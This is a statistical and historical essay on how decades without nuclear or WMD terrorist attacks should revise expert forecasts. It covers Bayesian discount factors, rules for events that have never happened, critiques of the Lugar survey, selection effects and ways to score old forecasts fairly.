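| 0.1% | 33% | 98% | 49% | 0.05 points |

The average rate falls from 2.7% to 1.2% a year. The chance of at least one attack in the next ten years falls from about 20% to about 10%.

The quiet years mainly reduced the probability of the highest rate. The two lower rates started with equal probability and are still close, at 40% and 49%, because both made a quiet period very likely. The expected number of attacks in 22 years is 0.22 at 1% a year and only 0.02 at 0.1%. It takes about 49 quiet years to reach odds of 20 to 1 favoring 1% over 7.1%, but about 333 to reach the same odds favoring 0.1% over 1%. Quiet decades are therefore decent evidence against high rates but almost useless for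 distinguishing a low rate from a very low one.

Allison's rate of 7.1% still accounts for more than half of the 2026 average, although it has only a tenth of the weight. Anyone who gives even modest weight to a high rate will therefore have an average well above 0.1%. Another 22 quiet years would cut the weight on Allison's rate to under 3% and the average to about 0.6%.

The size of the update also depends on the starting weights. Someone who gave Allison's rate a 90% weight in 2004, and split the rest equally between the other two, would have lowered their average yearly probability from 6.4% to 5.0%.

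### A general discount factor

People's beliefs about a rate rarely come in three neat lumps. A convenient way to describe a smooth spread of belief is the gamma distribution, which needs only a mean m and a number a, called the shape. The prior density is proportional to

λ^(a−1) × exp(−aλ/m)

Multiplying this by exp(−λT), the chance of T quiet years, gives

λ^(a−1) × exp(−(a/m + T)λ)

This is another gamma distribution with the same shape, and its mean is a/(a/m + T). Rearranging gives

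posterior mean = m × D, where D = 1 / (1 + mT/a)

To account for the quiet years, the forecaster multiplies the original estimate by the discount factor D. The product mT is the number of attacks the forecaster expected based on the original estimate.

A smaller shape a means the forecaster was less sure of the estimate and spread belief over a wider range of rates. One way to choose a is to ask how likely it seemed that the true rate was less than a tenth of the estimate. That chance is about 25% with a = 0.5, about 10% with a = 1, and practically zero with a = 10.

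The prior also acts like a small amount of imaginary data. A mean of 7.1% with a = 1 is equivalent to having seen one attack in 14 years. Adding 22 quiet years makes it one attack in 36 years, or 2.8% a year, so D is 0.39. With a = 0.5, the imaginary data is half an attack in seven years. The same 22 quiet years then lower the rate to 1.7%, so D is 0.24.

| Original estimate | Attacks expected in 22 years | D if a = 10 | D if a = 1 | D if a = 0.5 |
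|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1% | 1.56 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

How much the quiet years should lower a forecast depends on the forecast. A high, tentative estimate should fall by three quarters, while a low estimate should hardly move. Allison treated the weighting of his coin as known, which is the limiting case where a is infinite and D is exactly 1.

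A nuclear attack now would add one to the imaginary count, which would double the 2.8% to 5.5% and triple the 1.7% to 5.2%.

### Rules for events that have never happened

Some rules estimate a yearly rate from only the number of years without an event, with no starting forecast. The simplest is the rule of three, which puts an upper bound of 3/T on the rate after T years without an event. At a rate of 3/T, the chance of no event in T years is exp(−3), or about 5%, and at any higher rate it is lower. For 22 years the bound is about 14% a year, which is above Allison's estimate of 7.1% but below Garwin's 20%.

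Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate instead of a bound. It treats every yearly probability between 0 and 100% as equally likely before any data, and after T quiet years it puts the probability of an attack in the next year at 1/(T + 2). For 22 quiet years, that is about 4%.

The Jeffreys prior puts more of its weight near 0 and near 100%. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren 2013), an assessment of the risk of nuclear war, uses it for quantities about which nothing is known in advance. After T quiet years, the prior gives a yearly probability of 0.5/(T + 1), which is about 2% when T is 22.

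The same 22 years therefore yield 14%, 4% or 2%, depending on the method. The 14% is higher because it is an upper bound. The other two figures, 4% from Laplace's rule and 2% from the Jeffreys prior, differ only because they start from different priors. Both priors have an average of 50% a year, which is far above anything the experts predicted. With a starting mean that high, the gamma formula reduces to roughly a/T, where a is 1 for Laplace's rule and 0.5 for the Jeffreys prior, so Laplace's rule gives about twice the probability.

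In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed another method, which assumes that the present is a random moment in the whole wait for an event. If T years have already passed without the event, the chance that at least t more will pass without it is T/(T + t). After 22 quiet years, the chance of an attack in the next ten would be 10/32, or 31%. The gamma formula gives the same answer with a = 1 and a very high starting mean, so Gott's assumption has the same effect as a strong prior.

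*Probability of Attempted Armed Theft of Nuclear Weapons* (Nelson and Nelson, 2011) applies Gott's approach to US weapons, assuming that nobody has ever tried to steal one by force. Security planners often set the probability of an attempt to one and consider only what would happen if an attack came. Nelson and Nelson accept that this is good enough for comparing two ways to guard the same site. It fails when planners must divide money between sites that are not equally attractive to thieves, or want to credit a measure that deters people from trying.

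They combined Gott's reasoning, which uses only elapsed time, with a prior based on a constant frequency of attempts, and calculated how the estimates changed for a range of frequencies. This improves on Gott's formula alone, which would give the same answer whether the number of guards had doubled last year or all of them had been withdrawn.

### When the clock starts

All of these rules depend on which year a person starts counting from. For nuclear terrorism there are at least four candidates.

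| Clock starts | Quiet years to 2026 | Rule of three (upper bound) | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945, first nuclear weapons | 81 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1991, Soviet collapse | 35 | 8.6% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 1995, Tokyo subway attack | 31 | 9.7% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| 2004, Allison's book | 22 | 13.6% | 4.2% | 2.2% |

Starting in 1945 instead of 2004 cuts the estimates by a factor of about 3.5. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a National Academies study that the US Congress ordered, provides history that helps to judge which starting year is reasonable. In 1946 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer told a congressional hearing that someone could smuggle the components of a nuclear bomb into a city like New York and set it off. But officials were worried about Soviet agents, and the concern about terrorists came in the 1960s. If no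 terrorist group in the 1950s considered a nuclear attack, the absence of attacks in that decade is poor evidence about groups that do consider one.

The case for 1991 is that the Soviet collapse weakened security at nuclear sites, and thieves took kilogram quantities of highly enriched uranium or plutonium several times. The case for 1995 is that Aum Shinrikyo had pursued nuclear and biological weapons as well as the sarin it used in Tokyo. One could also argue for 2001, when al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States showed that some terrorists wanted to kill on a catastrophic scale, but nothing comparable to these events happened in 2004.

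An update to a forecast, though, should count quiet years only from when the forecast was made, which was 2004 for Allison's first. He knew then that no terrorist had ever used a nuclear weapon, so his 7.1% presumably accounted for the earlier quiet years. Applying D to all the years since 1945 would count those earlier years twice. For the same reason, only about nine years count against his second forecast, which implied a rate of 10.2% from the end of 2017. With a = 1, its discount factor is 0.52 and the rate falls to 5.3%.

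### Whether the rate stays the same

The formulas so far assume a constant rate. The National Academies warn that statistical data are valid only if the system that produced them has not changed, and new policies, technologies and political circumstances can all change it. Terrorist groups can appear quickly. The US intelligence community's annual threat assessment for 2014 did not mention Islamic State, which by June of that year had seized much of Iraq and Syria. Groups can also weaken. The US government judged that al-Qaeda had become substantially less able to launch catastrophic attacks after the deaths of its leaders.

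If the rate varies, the chance of a quiet period depends on the sum of the yearly rates. A quiet period is therefore evidence about the average rate over that period, and may be very weak evidence about the current rate. Suppose the rate was 1% for 20 years and then jumped to 5% for the last two. The sum is 0.30, so the chance of no attack in 22 years is 74%. If the rate had stayed at 1%, the chance would have been 80%. The 22 quiet years are only 1.08 times as likely under the constant rate, even though the current risk is five times higher in the other case.

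A forecaster can allow for this by giving older years less weight. If each year counts half as much as a year one decade later, the 22 years count as about 12. The discount factor for Allison's original rate with a = 1 then rises from 0.39 to 0.55. The forecaster also has to judge how quickly the weights should fall with age, because the record of quiet years doesn't determine this.

A constant rate may still be the best available assumption about future risk. The engineer Martin Hellman, writing about the failure of nuclear deterrence, argues that this assumption is necessary because people have little idea when periods of high risk will come. That is a good reason not to attempt a precise forecast of how the rate will vary, but it doesn't help when there is a specific reason to think the rate has just changed. The second phase of the congressional study, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis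 Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), treats a time horizon as part of any proper analysis because the risks change over time.

### Counting attempts instead of years

Hellman also considers risk per crisis. He thinks the world would need extreme luck to survive more than a few crises like the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. A year with such a crisis tests deterrence much more than a year without one.

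Lundgren follows this approach in his assessment of nuclear war, updating on crises rather than years. For the Cuban crisis, he averaged two contemporary estimates of the danger, about 42% (the middle of President Kennedy's range) and 1% (from Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy), to get a prior of 21.3%. He assumed that war would require a major military provocation first, with a 50% chance of war if one occurred. Since neither the provocation nor the war happened, the estimate fell to 11.5%. He then treated all the other Cold War crises together as equivalent to a second Cuban crisis, which lowered the estimate per crisis to 7.5%.

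For terrorism, the natural unit to count is a serious attempt. The yearly rate of attacks is the yearly number of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Matthew Bunn's model, which produced the 29% ten-year estimate that Allison cited, estimates these two separately. According to *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017), Bunn put the likelihood of a group trying to buy nuclear material on the black market at around 30% a year, and the chance of success at 20%. He based these numbers on Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both tried this and failed.

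Two failures are weak evidence that success is unlikely. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, both would fail 64% of the time. The formula for D works if mT becomes the expected number of successes, which is two times 20%, or 0.4. With a = 1, D is 1/(1 + 0.4) = 0.71, and the chance of success per attempt falls from 20% to 14%. This is a much smaller reduction than for Allison's rate, where D is 0.39, because two failed attempts provide less evidence than 22 quiet years seem to.

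Aum and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear weapons before 2004, so neither effort is new evidence against a forecast made that year. The National Academies found little public evidence that Islamic State had a focused nuclear weapons programme. If few groups have tried since 2004, the quiet years mainly show that serious attempts are rare and reveal little about how hard a bomb is to get. A forecaster who expects attempts to stay rare can still use the low overall rate, but the record would be much less reassuring if attempts became more common.

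### Failed programmes and near misses

Discovering a failed programme raises the estimate of how often groups try and lowers the estimate of how likely each attempt is to succeed. These effects can nearly cancel. With a Jeffreys prior for both the frequency of attempts and the chance of success, two failed nuclear efforts in the 35 years since 1991 give estimates of about 7% a year and 17% per attempt, or an overall rate of 1.2% a year. If investigators discovered a third failed effort, the frequency would rise to 10% a year and the chance of success would fall to 12.5%, so the overall rate would hardly change, rising to 1.25%.

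How a programme failed can matter more than the fact that it failed. Neither Aum nor al-Qaeda obtained the nuclear material it wanted, so their failures don't show whether they could have built a bomb with it. The National Academies report that analysts disagree on that question. Some argue that terrorists would lack the know-how that comes only from experience. But repeated government studies have found it plausible that a sophisticated group could make a crude bomb, and states have almost always succeeded in their first nuclear test. The comparison with states probably overstates terrorists' chances, because states have laboratories and money and don't have to evade the police.

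Any long project would also face what the political scientist Jacob Shapiro calls the terrorist's dilemma. Leaders must communicate with their operatives to control them, but every message and meeting raises the risk of discovery. Failures caused by this dilemma are relevant to biological and chemical programmes as well as nuclear ones.

Near misses generally push an estimate up, and a single one can have a large effect. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence. Lundgren rated the relative danger of each Cold War nuclear mishap and counted the Petrov incident as the only one that anyone mistook for an attack. Including that one mistake raised his estimate of the chance that mishaps would have caused a nuclear war during the Cold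 War from 14.6% to 34.9%.

Petrov reported the alarm as false, and since he was part of the system, it arguably worked. Lundgren acknowledges this reading but counts the incident as a genuine mistake by the Soviet command. More than half of his estimate for mishaps depends on that decision, which is a reason to treat the estimate with care.

Analysts face similar choices when they count incidents in terrorism databases. The Global Terrorism Database lists 13 events with radiological weapons, according to the National Academies. Ten of them are the work of one person, who sent envelopes of radioactive minerals to Japanese government offices over three days to draw attention to alleged smuggling. An analyst could count 13 near misses, or four by treating the envelopes as one incident, or three by leaving them out as a protest. The International Atomic Energy Agency's database of incidents involving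 nuclear material relies on voluntary reports from governments and is incomplete. The National Academies advise analysts to use near misses as statistical data only after checking that they still apply, because people may have fixed whatever went wrong.

### Whether anyone can infer a probability at all

The political scientist Matthew Kocher objects to estimating this probability at all. No terrorist group has ever used or possessed a nuclear weapon, so he argues that there is no data from which to form reliable beliefs about when one would. He gives the alarming forecasts essentially no credibility and thinks the real problem is how to make policy while knowing very little. His gut feeling is that the odds are extremely low, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

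Gary Ackerman, who helped compile the count of biological incidents in CTC Sentinel, replied in the comments under Kocher's post that he found Allison's estimates somewhat alarmist. He had also thought the earlier surveys insufficiently scientific, so he ran his own, a Delphi study over several months with experts from many fields. Its results were very similar to those of the earlier surveys. He concluded that the probability is low but neither zero nor trivial.

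Kocher answered that the probability is obviously above zero, since the event is possible. He denied that anyone could say with confidence whether it was above a trivial level, which he suggested setting at 1% over ten years. Agreement among experts doesn't help if none of them has a way to make accurate predictions, because they are all guessing. He did see value in thinking through the steps of an attack, since each step is a place to put an obstacle.

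Kocher is right that experts who read the same books and know the same two failed programmes can easily agree on a wrong number. But he goes too far when he says that there are no data. Twenty-two years without an attack are data, and they make Garwin's 20% a year very hard to defend. Kocher's objection is much stronger for low probabilities. He draws the line between trivial and serious risk at 1% over ten years, or about 0.1% a year. That is the lowest rate in the three-way example, and the quiet years barely distinguish it from a rate ten times higher.

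Downes and Hobbs make the objection in more detail. They borrow the geographer John Adams's division of risks into those people perceive directly, those they perceive through science, such as cholera, and "virtual" risks, for which there is too little information to give meaningful probabilities. Their example of a virtual risk is an invasion by hostile aliens. Analysts normally judge an unfamiliar risk by comparing it with similar events of known frequency. They argue that nuclear terrorism differs too much from any such events for even the best analyst to do this.

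They support this with the wide spread of published estimates. The lowest is one in three billion, which they attribute to the political scientist John Mueller, and the highest is Allison's, at more than one in two. They present both as annual probabilities, but Allison's covered ten years. Converting Allison's estimate to 7.1% a year narrows the gap from about nine orders of magnitude to about eight, which hardly weakens their point.

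Downes and Hobbs also object to models that multiply the probabilities of successive steps, because terrorists adapt. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but hostage-taking and assassination attempts increased. To assign a probability to each step, an analyst must already know how a group would plan and respond, which is what the model is supposed to explain. Downes and Hobbs would still use the models to organise thinking and find out where experts disagree, but would stop treating the final number as a measurement.

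The comparison with aliens is a fair criticism of the rules that use only elapsed time, since Laplace's rule gives a 4% yearly chance of an alien invasion to anyone who starts counting in 2004. It is less fair to nuclear terrorism, because the groups, the thefts and the failed purchases are real. If experts know very little, their priors should be wide, which means a small a. The 22 years without an attack should then reduce a high estimate, such as 7.1% a year, by more than if the experts were sure of it, though Downes and Hobbs do not draw this conclusion.

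Jane Booker argues, in a volume on nuclear risk edited by James Scouras, that expert knowledge may be the only source of information about events that nobody has seen. She adds that even when data are plentiful, people decide what to collect and how to interpret it. These are reasons not to exclude expert judgement from the estimate, but they do not show that the experts' numbers are reliable.

### What risk analysts now accept

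The National Academies committee agrees with much of the sceptics' case. Its first overall conclusion is that little direct evidence exists for empirical estimates of the probability of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism. It adds that, given the uncertainties, it is unclear how relevant an overall risk figure is to policy. But it recommends that analysts draw on several kinds of evidence, state their assumptions and show how these affect the result, rather than give up on probabilities. The 2024 report adds that Bayesian methods can help when samples are small.

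Views on modelling what terrorists want have also shifted. Earlier National Academies reports largely concluded that standard engineering methods could not include an adversary's intentions, but a 2016 report on lessons from the Fukushima nuclear accident accepted that risk assessments could.

The committee accepts that expert opinion is often all that is available, but describes several ways such opinion goes wrong. Adding detail to a story makes it seem more likely, even though each added condition makes it less likely. In one experiment, people judged the chance of an unnatural death to be about 70% higher when they estimated accidents, homicides and other causes separately and added them up. People can easily make the same error when they judge detailed scenarios of nuclear terrorism.

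Experts are also too sure of themselves. In a study by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, people gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time. The ranges missed 41% of the time, and 23% after a round of feedback. People this overconfident will choose too large an a in the gamma formula, so they will lower their estimates too little after a quiet period. An analyst who builds a prior from experts' stated ranges should probably widen them first.

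The committee suggests that relative risks may be more useful to a decision maker than absolute ones. Comparing how much a new detector or better guards would reduce the danger is often easier than estimating how likely an attack is, and the result may hold across a wide range of yearly rates. The comparison can't determine how much to spend on nuclear security in total, which also depends on the overall level of risk.

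One method on the committee's list estimates that overall level only to an order of magnitude. Analysts begin with an upper and a lower bound so extreme that nobody would defend them, then move the bounds closer together until they reach a range that they can't easily rule out. The committee notes that few people have tested this approach. Quiet years bring the upper bound down, to about 14% a year if counted from 2004, but they can't raise the lower bound, because no number of years without an attack is evidence against a rate of one in three billion.

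## Which warnings get counted

Anyone checking old forecasts of WMD terrorism will find Allison's, Garwin's and the Graham-Talent commission's first, because other writers have quoted them for years. That makes them a poor sample of what experts believed. A forecaster who wrote in 2004 that nuclear terrorism was very unlikely gave reporters no headline, and sceptics of the warnings had no reason to look that forecast up after the decade passed without a nuclear terrorist attack.

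People also classify warnings after they know the outcome. If terrorists had destroyed a city in 2009, people would now cite Allison's book as a warning that governments ignored. A list of failed warnings includes only those that no attack followed, so its length doesn't show how often such warnings fail.

Sceptics also sometimes count remarks about what is possible as forecasts. President Kennedy said he saw "the possibility" that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The political scientist John Mueller treats this as typical of generations of alarmists. Allison (2009), in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, counts only eight and a half nuclear states four decades later, with North Korea as the half, but credits the warning with prompting the treaty that kept the number down. Kennedy gave no probability, so nobody can count his remark as a failed forecast.

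### How later writers used the Lugar survey

Baxter and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory provide the best evidence on how forecasts spread. They searched for every document that cited the Lugar survey between 2005 and mid-2023, found 119, and sorted them by attitude.

| How the document treats the survey | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Praises it or reports on it at length | 7 | 6% |
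| Repeats its results without comment | 83 | 70% |
| Raises doubts but uses the numbers anyway | 15 | 13% |
| Criticises its method or results | 14 | 12% |

They call the first three groups "uncritical", which gives their headline figure of 88%. That seems a little harsh on the 15 documents that expressed doubts. One of them, a study of nuclear detectors, warned that the numbers were probably too high. Counting all 15 as critical lowers the uncritical share to 76%. That is still a large majority, even though the survey's sponsor had written that it was not a scientific poll.

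Most writers also left out how much the experts disagreed. Only 14 of the 94 documents that cited specific values mentioned the spread, although answers to the ten-year questions ranged from 0% to 100%. Writers cited the four ten-year questions about attacks nearly three times as often as the five-year ones, which had lower averages. The higher numbers may not be the only reason, since a decade is a natural period to quote. The nuclear question drew the most citations, 51 against 36 for dirty bombs, even though it had the lowest ten-year average of the four. The horror of the event probably attracted writers more than the size of the estimate did.

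Some retellings distorted the numbers. Lugar's figure of up to 70% over ten years covered any WMD attack, but Digges (2005) reported it under a headline about a 70% chance of a nuclear terrorist act. Digges was writing for the Bellona Foundation, an environmental group that had taken part in the survey. A blog post that Baxter and colleagues reproduce turned a 30% to 40% chance of attack into a 30% to 40% increase in the chance, and another blogger understated the radiological estimate. In the Belfer Center's *WMD Panel Releases Report to Congress*, a press release from Allison's research centre, former senator Graham strengthens the commission's forecast of an attack from "more likely than not" to "likely".

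Baxter and colleagues could not reproduce Lugar's 70% for ten years, or his 50% for five, from any combination of the averages or medians. But treating the four kinds of attack as independent and using the medians gives 67% and 48%. Those round to Lugar's figures, so his staff may have calculated them that way.

### Who gains from a high number

Carl Bialik, who wrote about statistics for The Wall Street Journal, criticised the survey within weeks of its release in 2005. He argued that weapons experts tend to overstate the risk, because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable and brings them prominence and funding. Politicians who commission such surveys usually want to raise awareness, and alarming results serve that aim best.

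The second half of his argument has good support. Dan Diller, who helped to organise the survey, told Baxter and colleagues that the final report focused on the percentages because the team knew they would get the most news coverage, although the organisers thought the written answers about policy were more informative. Benjamin Friedman of the libertarian Cato Institute made a similar charge against the Graham-Talent commission. According to Security Management's *Nuclear Threat*, he said its report contained no analysis to justify the 2013 forecast, which seemed designed to change policy through frightening headlines.

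The first half is harder to establish. Lugar published the respondents' names but not their individual answers, so no respondent gained fame by giving a high number. A respondent might still have wanted to please Lugar, who personally telephoned some of them to encourage them to take part. Some people also have incentives to downplay threats, since an academic can build a reputation on debunking them and a think tank that wants smaller government has reason to welcome low estimates.

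Selection may matter more than exaggeration. The philosopher Michael Huemer, another of the survey's critics, points out that people who already worry about threats to national security are the most likely to become experts on them. Such people can be sincere and still give high estimates as a group. There is a hint of this in the survey's question about non-proliferation spending, where 79% of the 84 respondents thought their own country spent too little and none thought it spent too much. Anonymity and a good scoring rule discourage experts from exaggerating, but neither changes who becomes an expert.

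Some of the high answers may have reflected uncertainty rather than exaggeration or conviction. On the ten-year nuclear question, 13 of 79 respondents gave an answer between 50% and 59%, while only one answered in the forties and one in the sixties. Baxter and colleagues infer that many experts simply wrote 50%. People often say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea. If all 13 meant that, replacing their answers with the panel's median of 20% would lower the average from 29.2% to about 24%.

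### Low estimates and failed reassurances

A list of warnings that quotes only the Lugar survey's average of 29.2% for the ten-year nuclear question leaves out lower estimates from the time. At the Cato Institute's discussion of the commission's report, Mueller called the chance of terrorists getting nuclear weapons "almost vanishingly small". Jim Walsh of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed himself between those who thought an attack nearly certain and those who thought it nearly impossible. In the Lugar survey itself, 35 of the 79 people who answered the question put the chance below 20%.

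Downes and Hobbs present Mueller's figure of one in three billion as a yearly chance, but like Allison's figure at the other end of their range, it may not be yearly. Mueller listed 20 steps that a group would have to complete. If each has an even chance of success, the chance of completing all 20 is about one in a million, a figure that Allison quotes from Mueller. If each has one chance in three, the result is about one in 3.5 billion. Multiplying these chances gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds, not a yearly chance.

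Allison objects that Mueller's list of 20 steps is too long. Some steps come before the attempt itself, so any group making an attempt has already completed them. Others are unnecessary, such as placing a technically skilled team in the target country in advance. Mueller also assumes that the owners would notice stolen material was missing, but Allison says nobody had reported a loss in any of 18 known seizures. At even odds per step, removing ten of the 20 steps raises the chance of success from about one in a million to about one in a thousand.

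Mueller's forecast has a nearly perfect score for the years since 2004, but so does any forecast of 0.1% a year. The absence of a catastrophic attack over that period favours Mueller's lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.02. A collection of reassurances that look accurate would therefore mislead readers in the same way as a collection of failed warnings.

Some reassurances did fail. In 1975 Brian Jenkins, a leading American scholar of terrorism, wrote that terrorists seemed to want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead. Allison describes this as the expert consensus until the Tokyo subway attack, and intelligence officials later admitted that nobody had been paying attention to Aum Shinrikyo. Jenkins reversed his view in 2006, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. His original claim can't be scored because it had no deadline or probability. Schelling's "may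 acquire" can't be scored either, but people still remember it as a failed prediction.

### A warning that came true

In January 1999 President Bill Clinton told The New York Times that a terrorist group was highly likely to launch or threaten a chemical or biological attack on American soil within the next few years. The anthrax letters, a biological attack in the United States, followed less than three years later, within the period he gave. Clinton's forecast rarely appears beside Allison's, although Clinton was far more prominent.

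Clinton's forecast was right overall, but it probably failed as a prediction that a terrorist group would use a biological weapon. It covered threats as well as attacks, and anthrax hoaxes were already common in the United States when he spoke, so the part about threats was close to certain. The anthrax letters matched the forecast less well, because Clinton spoke of a group. The US Justice Department concluded that one army scientist, Bruce Ivins, had sent them alone, though he died before any trial.

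If "highly likely" means 85%, Clinton's forecast gets a Brier score of 0.02 as a hit and 0.72 as a miss. Counting it as a hit would noticeably improve the average record of official warnings, but not the record of warnings about catastrophe, because his wording set no minimum number of deaths.

### Several forecasts, few forecasters

The famous forecasts came from a small circle of people. Allison wrote the 2004 book and took part in both the Lugar survey and the 2008 commission. He also signed the National Security Advisory Group's *Worst Weapons in Worst Hands* (July 2005), a report on the nuclear terror threat. Former defense secretary William Perry chaired the group, and another member, Wendy Sherman, later served with Allison on the commission.

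When Allison answered his critics in 2009, he cited several of these sources as support. He noted that Perry thought Allison's odds of over 50% were too low, and he called the commission's judgement "unanimous and unambiguous". He also pointed out that the 29% from Bunn's model was identical to the average in the Lugar survey. But Bunn, his Harvard colleague, had chosen plausible values for inputs that nobody knew. Baxter and colleagues list the article presenting his model among the documents that cite the survey. Bunn therefore knew the survey's result by the time he published, so the match, which may be a coincidence, is not independent confirmation.

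Statisticians have a simple way to express how much information such overlapping opinions contain. Suppose n forecasters each make an error of about the same typical size, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between any two of their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of their forecasts is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

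independent forecasters. With three forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 1.5. With 85 forecasters and a correlation of only 0.2, it comes to about five. Adding more people never raises the number above 1/ρ, because they all share the part of the error that comes from reading the same intelligence reports and worrying about the same groups.

Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of WMD terrorism, so these numbers only illustrate the effect. Correlation weakens Allison's claim that experts were virtually unanimous about the danger, since much of their agreement may have had a common origin. A sceptic who counts the book, the survey and the commission as three separate failures also overlooks that possible common origin.

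### A panel chosen in advance

The Lugar survey is a fairer test than any collection of famous warnings. Lugar's staff invited 132 experts, and 85 replied, long before anyone knew what would happen, so nobody was picked because their forecasts had failed. The averages include the optimists' answers as well as the pessimists'. The sample still has Huemer's problem, since the staff picked people they knew or knew of.

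The survey asked about four kinds of attack over ten years. The biological and chemical questions concerned a "major" terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities", and the radiological one a dirty bomb that affected a major portion of a city. The nuclear question required only an attack with a nuclear explosion. If the four average answers were right and the four events were independent, the chance that none of them would happen was

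0.708 × 0.674 × 0.695 × 0.602 = 0.20

If the panel's averages were exactly right, the chance of a decade with none of these attacks was therefore one in five. A forecaster who gave each kind of attack a 1% chance would have put the chance of such a quiet decade at 96%, so the quiet decade favours that forecaster over the panel by about 4.8 to 1. Using the panel's medians instead, the chance of a quiet decade is 33% and the ratio falls to 2.9 to 1. The survey did badly, but bad luck remains a possible explanation.

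It is doubtful that the four risks are independent. A group able to make one of these weapons might well be able to make another, and good intelligence work would reduce all four risks. If attacks of different kinds tend to occur in the same decades, quiet decades are more common than they would be if the risks were independent. This can raise the chance of a quiet decade to at most 60%, which is the chance of a decade with no radiological attack.

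Multiplying the averages also hides disagreement among the experts. Imagine that half of a panel gives each of the four kinds of attack a 60% chance and the other half gives each 5%. All four averages are then 32.5%, close to Lugar's, and multiplying them gives a 21% chance of no attack. But the pessimists' estimates imply a 3% chance of no attack and the optimists' imply 81%, which averages 42%. The real figure for Lugar's panel must depend on how consistently the same people gave high estimates. Researchers asked Lugar's office for the anonymous individual answers in 2005, but the office declined, citing privacy.

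The conclusion would change if one of the chemical attacks in Iraq or Syria qualified. The deadliest of the chlorine bombs in Iraq killed a few dozen people, though the explosives seem to have caused most of the deaths. In August 2013, sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, and the US government put the toll at more than 1,400. That was a major attack, but the survey's chemical question covered only attacks by terrorists, and the United States and many other governments blame the Syrian government for Ghouta.

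| Attacks that qualify | Chance if the survey's averages were right | Chance at 1% for each kind | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 96% | The 1% rival, by 4.8 to 1 |
| Chemical only | 8.8% | 0.97% | The survey, by 9.0 to 1 |

By the experts' average estimates, the most likely outcome was exactly one of the four kinds of attack, with a 40% chance. Counting the chlorine bombs would therefore turn a poor forecast into a rather good one. Baxter and colleagues count none of the four as having occurred, which seems the better reading if explosives caused most of the deaths. Still, how we judge 85 experts should not depend on the meaning of "numerous fatalities", which the survey never defined.

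Baxter and colleagues call the panel's predictive ability poor, arguing that good predictors would have given answers close to zero. That standard is too strict, because an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen. In their rough Bayesian calculation, offered only as an illustration, the absence of attacks modestly lowers the panel's average estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, from 29.2% to 23.2%.

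The survey also asked how many new nuclear states there would be, which provides a second check on the same respondents' forecasts. The median respondent expected two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. One respondent recalled these and other "pessimistic findings" in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009), as the first deadline approached. North Korea, which held its first test in 2006, is the only country publicly known to have become one since the survey. The five-year forecast was close, but the longer ones were several times too high. This is some evidence that the panel overestimated long-term nuclear dangers in general, although the spread of weapons among states is a different problem from terrorism.

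### Whether survivors see a biased record

Another selection effect is that only survivors can examine the record. If a disaster would kill everyone, anyone who looks back will find that it has not happened, however likely it was. The likelihood ratio between a high risk and a low one is therefore 1, so the survivors' record is no evidence about the risk. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this distortion the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

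The effect depends on the share of people who would survive. Let q be the chance of a quiet period and s the share of people left alive if there is an attack. One simple way to correct for selection is to ask how likely a randomly chosen person, among all those left alive across the possible outcomes, is to look back on a quiet period:

q / (q + (1 − q)s)

If nobody would survive an attack, s is 0 and the chance of seeing a quiet decade is 100%, whatever the value of q. Allison estimates that half a million people are within half a mile of Times Square on a working day, and that a nuclear explosion there at noon would kill them all, about 0.006% of the world's population. With q at 49%, as in Allison's first forecast, the correction raises the chance of seeing a quiet decade by less than 0.002 percentage points.

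The effect grows with the death toll. The 49% becomes about 52% for a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, and 66% for one that killed half. But catastrophic WMD terrorism starts at a thousand deaths, and almost all potential observers would survive nearly any attack in that category. The deaths of potential observers therefore can't explain the lack of a nuclear attack on a city. That argument has force only for risks of extinction or something close to it, and quiet years are correspondingly weaker evidence about those risks.

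### What a fair scoring exercise would need

A fair exercise would begin by choosing forecasts without regard to how they turned out. Researchers could include every respondent to a set of surveys, or every numerical or verbal estimate that a fixed search finds in journals, magazines, newspapers and official reports between two dates. A search that wide would include Walsh and Mueller as well as Allison, and Clinton's forecast as well as the commission's. Before scoring the forecasts, the researchers would have to decide what number a phrase such as "highly likely" stands for, and leave out statements too vague to convert. Survey organisers would have to release individual answers. Baxter and colleagues suggest labelling respondents A, B and C, which protects their privacy while letting an analyst see whether the same people were pessimistic about everything.

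Somebody who doesn't know the outcomes should then write the resolution criteria, including a minimum number of deaths and a rule for attacks in which explosives caused most of the deaths. For old forecasts, few qualified people don't already know the outcomes, so the next best approach is to choose several interpretations before scoring and publish the score under each. Forecasts that share an author or source, or cover the same years, should count as a cluster. The scores should also be compared with a baseline, such as forecasting 1% every time, because almost any low forecast looks impressive after a decade without a catastrophic attack.

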